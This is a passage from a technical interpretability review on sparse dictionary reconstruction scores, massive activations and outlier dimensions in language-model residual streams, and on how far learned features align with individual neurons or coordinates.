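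The medians also don't show differences between layers. In Gemma Scope, the ratio is about 1.04 to 1.06 at the early and late layers tested, but reaches 1.25 in the middle of the 2B model and 1.56 in the middle of the 9B model. At that 9B layer, PC1 holds about 36% of the variance even without special tokens. The ratio of 1.56 is much lower than the 3.3 for the 9B model in the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained with the start token included.

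In Gemma Scope 2, PC1 still holds roughly half the variance at the early and middle layers tested after special tokens are excluded. One of the layer 7 dictionaries has a total FVU of 0.050 and a content FVU, measured outside PC1, of 0.106. A reader would therefore see 95% of the variance explained, although the dictionary explains only 89% of the variance outside PC1. Rescaling each layer by a single number can't change this. The measurements cover only the 1B model, the second smallest of the five in the suite, and the larger models may differ.

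### Two ratios for the same GPT-2 dictionary

OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries have a ratio of 1.03 when Delisle and Tan compute the error on normalized activations, and 10.9 when they compute it in the model's original units. Converting a reconstruction back to those units means multiplying it by the token's saved norm and adding the token's saved coordinate average. This doesn't change the relative accuracy of each token's reconstruction, but tokens with large norms now count far more in both the error and the variance.

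Suppose that in the spike model, the first token in every 128 has a vector 36 times as long as the others. In original units, the spike contributes 36²/128 ≈ 10 times as much variance as everything else, so the ratio is about 11. After normalization, the spike direction accounts for under 1% of the variance, and the ratio is about 1.01. The measured 1.03 is slightly higher, probably because some other direction now has the largest variance.

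Both values are correct, but they apply to different scores. Gao and colleagues report errors on normalized activations, so massive activations barely inflate their published scores. If someone restored the norms and reported the same dictionary's variance explained in the residual stream, the score would be much higher but would barely measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the content.

Another argument for normalized units is that the next block reads a normalized copy of the stream. But blocks add their outputs to the unnormalized stream, so a reconstruction that goes back into the model must also have the correct norm.

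### How to read the ratio for Qwen-Scope

The median ratio of 98.8 for unfiltered *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries reflects errors they add rather than ordinary content they miss. At layer 7, the two dictionaries tested have a total FVU of 1.02 and 1.10, so over all tokens they do worse than always predicting the mean. Their content FVU is 178 and 243. Values this high come from large errors in directions where the activations hardly vary.

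These errors come from a few tokens. All three cutoffs that Delisle and Tan tried (5, 10 and 20 times the median norm) removed the same 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18, or about one token per 128-token text. After this removal, content FVU at layer 7 fell to 0.25 and 0.21, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed almost no tokens and left the ratio at 4.0, while the cutoffs of 5 and 10 lowered it to about 1.09.

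The dictionaries therefore work normally on the tokens they were meant for and fail on tokens with massive activations, which their training excluded. Nearly every prompt contains at least one such token, so a user who runs the dictionaries on whole prompts needs to apply a similar filter first.

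## Measurements of how far learned features align with coordinates

Researchers have measured how far features align with individual neurons in MLP hidden layers, where theory gives a reason to expect alignment. In one small model, about 8% of the dictionary latents for such a layer lie mostly on ten neurons or fewer. There seems to be no comparable measurement for the residual stream, only unverified remarks that some latents match outlier dimensions. Other experiments show that single residual coordinates can have a function of their own, but this can be true even if most features involve hundreds of coordinates.

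### Dictionary latents in an MLP's hidden layer

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) measured how far features align with coordinates in gelu-1l, a one-layer language model with 2,048 MLP neurons and 512 residual coordinates. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and was trained on two billion tokens. Nanda excluded the roughly 60% of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. For each of the others, he squared the entries of the decoder vector and calculated what share of the total came from the largest entry and what share came from the next nine.

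| Class | Criterion | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Largest entry above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| A few neurons | All remaining latents | 4.0% |
| Many neurons | Ten largest entries together below 35% | 92.1% |

Nanda had expected more latents in the first two classes. Only a few neurons fire on any given input, so a dictionary should benefit from learning single neurons or small groups of them. A latent for words in title case did depend mainly on one neuron, but such latents were rare.

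However, the last class, latents that depend on many neurons, includes some that are much more concentrated than a random direction. In a random unit vector with 2,048 entries, the ten largest entries hold only about 5% of the squared length. A latent with 30% of its squared length in its top ten neurons is about six times as concentrated, but is still put in this class.

Nanda found that almost all latents had higher kurtosis than random Gaussian vectors. For a unit vector v with d entries that average about zero, kurtosis is d Σ vₖ⁴, so a single large entry raises it sharply. If one neuron accounts for 10% of the squared length and the rest looks random, kurtosis rises from 3 to about 23. Most latents therefore seem to be partly, but not fully, aligned with certain neurons.

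The true features may be more concentrated than these figures suggest. The MLP's output matrix maps 2,048 numbers to 512, so three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space cannot affect the rest of the model. A large part of each decoder vector lies in those dimensions. Nanda also could not rule out that the dictionary had learned noisy versions of features that depend on fewer neurons.

### Circuits of neurons and coordinates

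Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each kind of unit, they did the following:

1. They estimated how much each unit contributes to the difference between the two verbs' scores, using 300 pairs of sentences per task.
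2. They kept the units with the largest contributions as the circuit.
3. They replaced all other units with their average activations and checked whether the preference survived on 40 new pairs.
4. They also replaced only the circuit and checked whether the preference disappeared.

Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The comparison is useful because the output is a linear map of the neurons' activations, expressed in residual-stream coordinates. There are more neurons than output coordinates, so the smaller circuits don't come from having fewer units to choose from. The result fits the theory that individual neurons are special because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, while nothing comparable happens to the output coordinates.

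With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Circuits of dictionary latents need about as many units, even though they could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues also found individual neurons with a recognisable role. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

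These findings are compatible with Nanda's 92%, because circuit size measures how many units matter for one behaviour, whereas Nanda's measure describes the direction of each latent. A task can depend on 200 neurons even if each also takes part in many other features. The models also differ greatly in size and MLP design.

### Indirect evidence from residual-stream dictionaries

In 2023, an interpretability researcher compared residual-stream dictionaries for small Pythia models to find latents that recurred across them. The latent with the closest matches across many layers and model sizes seemed to fire at the beginning and end of the first sentence. The researcher wrote on a forum that this latent appeared to line up with the outlier dimensions Dettmers had described, but had not yet verified this.

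If the match is real, the latent more likely represents massive activations than the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found at the large majority of positions. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur on the first token and the first period or line break, which is close to the latent's firing pattern. The researcher's texts were also 25 tokens long, so first tokens made up 4% of the data and would have strongly influenced the dictionary.

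The forum observation and the unpublished evidence that Caples and Neuhaus mention both concern only the outlier direction, not ordinary features. A latent that reconstructs PC1, such as those that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, does not have to align with a coordinate.

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* gives indirect evidence against the idea that features generally align with coordinates. In layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream, dictionary latents had higher automatic interpretability scores than every baseline tested. The post concludes that features are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis". But interpretability scores don't measure how a latent's decoder vector is distributed over the coordinates.

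### A direct measurement for the residual stream

Kurtosis of the activations, which Elhage and colleagues measured, cannot settle the question because a few outliers are enough to raise it. Nanda's measure would work better, since it looks at each decoder vector separately. For a decoder vector v, the share of the squared length on the m largest coordinates is

Cₘ(v) = (sum of the m largest vₖ²) / Σ vₖ²

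The value for a random direction depends on the number of coordinates. Approximate averages are:

| Coordinates | Largest coordinate | Ten largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 2,048 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 0.35% | 2.7% |

A researcher would compute C₁ and C₁₀ for every live latent, compare them with these baselines, then set the outlier coordinates to zero in each decoder vector and repeat the calculation. If a latent in a model with 4,096 coordinates has 20% of its squared length on an outlier coordinate and otherwise points in a random direction, its C₁ would fall from 20% to about 0.35%. A latent that lies on an ordinary coordinate would keep its high value, so only the second calculation tests whether features align with ordinary coordinates.

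Random unit vectors are an imperfect baseline because ordinary coordinates can also differ in scale. If a tenth of these coordinates had ten times the variance of the others, random vectors with the same variances would have a kurtosis of about 9, even though none of the vectors aligns with a coordinate. A better baseline would be random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. It would also help to check which coordinates are largest in each latent. If nearly all latents have large entries in the same few coordinates, the cause is probably a difference in scale. Latents that concentrate on different coordinates would be much stronger evidence that features align with coordinates.

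Most of this requires only the decoder weights, which several public suites provide. Finding the outlier coordinates and computing the covariance require a sample of activations.

### Last-layer coordinates that favour frequent tokens

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the final layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the activations it uses to predict the next token after each passage. Because they measured only at the end of each passage, spikes on the first token do not affect the results. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer.

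The table shows what happened when they set the outliers to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
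| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, as we would expect if the outliers push predictions toward a small set of common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" account for 7.5% of the correct answers.

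The model computes a token's score by multiplying each coordinate's activation by the corresponding entry in the token's unembedding vector and adding up the products. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers together contribute about as much to the scores of the tokens they promote as the other 5,084 coordinates do. When a rarer token fits the context, the other coordinates' contributions can outweigh those of the outliers. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions nearly cancel out, which may be why removing them has so little effect.

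Zeroing a coordinate that is normally very large also puts the model in an unusual state, so the loss of accuracy may overstate how much information the coordinate carries. A perfectly constant outlier would add the same amount to a token's score in every context, and a dictionary could represent the outlier with its bias instead of a latent. In Pythia-12B, however, many outliers vary with the frequency of the token the model predicts. Replacing each outlier with its average instead of zeroing it would show how much this variation matters.

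The results are weak evidence about dictionaries for middle layers, because most of the final-layer outliers are not outliers earlier in the model. Unlike activations earlier in the stream, those in the final layer have also passed through the last normalization, which can scale each coordinate separately. Macocco and colleagues trace part of the outliers' size to large weights and biases in that normalization. The architecture itself can therefore single out coordinates at this point.

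### How coordinate 275 came to represent token frequency

An informal study tracked coordinate 275 of a GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates from the start of training. By step 600, the coordinate signalled uncertainty. If the final vector pointed along it, the model would predict each token at roughly its overall frequency in the training data. Neurons could then push the coordinate in one direction in ambiguous contexts and in the other when they detected a specific fact. The model has no output bias, which could have stored the token frequencies instead.

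The study traces this role to the random starting weights:

1. The embedding of "the", which makes up 3.4% of the training data, happened to have its most extreme value (−3.72) in coordinate 275.
2. The first training step lowered that coordinate in the unembedding vectors of tokens that often follow "the". These tokens tend to be common ones.
3. A negative value in coordinate 275 now raised the scores of common tokens, so the MLPs learned to push it further down. This affected 98% of activations, which strengthened the same pattern at later steps.

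Coordinates 360 and 573 had similar roles. The direction that best reproduced the token frequencies combined coordinates 275, 360 and 573 in a ratio of roughly 2:1:1. A latent with these proportions would have two thirds of its squared length on coordinate 275, so it would easily pass Nanda's threshold for a large entry.

The random starting value can be only part of the explanation. The value of −3.72 accounts for only about 1.8% of the embedding's squared length, and plain gradient descent would respond to the whole vector rather than to its largest entry. Something that treats coordinates separately, such as Adam, must have concentrated the effect. The study also includes a toy model in which plain gradient descent concentrates a pattern in one coordinate, but only because that coordinate was given a much larger starting value than the other.

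Macocco and colleagues also found that outliers appear early in training, but only after the models have begun to predict frequent words by other means. Coordinate 275 took on its role within the first few steps, so the two cases may have different origins.

### Training coordinates to carry concepts

Features are more likely to align with coordinates when the training objective depends on them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron can read from or write to only a few residual coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would usually make many of the zero weights nonzero and break the sparsity constraint, so the stream lacks rotation symmetry.

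*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that these models' circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons and residual coordinates that match natural concepts, but that making the weights sparser reduces capability. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but argues that the pruning method used to find the circuits can misrepresent how the model works. The examples show that training can give coordinates a meaning, but they are weak evidence about ordinary language models.

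### Directions that depend on the model's prediction

In August 2026, Guda proposed a different sense of "privileged" in forum posts and a preprint, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, which has not been peer reviewed. Directions that are privileged in this sense depend on the token the model is about to predict. They would rotate with the model if we rotated all of it, so they are no reason to expect features to align with coordinates.

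The method removes the activation's component along the predicted token's unembedding vector. It then sorts the remaining directions by how much the activation varies along them across prompts. Group D contains the directions with the most variance, S contains those with the next most, and F contains the rest, which is over 99% of the stream in nearly all of the 18 models tested.

Guda tested whether the groups have different functions by applying a fixed random rotation within one group at every step while ten models continued 80 story openings. The last column gives the share of continuations that became a different kind of response, such as a comment on the request instead of a story.

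| Directions rotated | Average position of first changed token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| 12 random dimensions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

Guda interprets this as an ordering by closeness to the prediction, though D, S and F are all exactly perpendicular to the prediction direction and the method orders them by variance. Rotating a group with more variance generally moves the activation further, so we would expect earlier and larger changes from D regardless of whether this interpretation is right. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that the geometric analysis still needs a comparison with directions for tokens the model did not predict.

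The prediction direction is several times more aligned with the directions of greatest variance than chance would predict. It lies about 84–87° from them, while a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically lies about 89.3° from any given axis. Guda describes the 84–87° angles as strikingly close to perpendicular, but a random direction would typically be even closer.

Guda also found that in F, prompts from the same group were usually less alike than prompts from different groups. This could happen simply because D and S contain most of the differences between group averages, so the vectors that remain within each group add up to roughly zero. In a group of 16 prompts with vectors of similar length, the average cosine between two members would then be about −1/15, compared with about zero for prompts from different groups.
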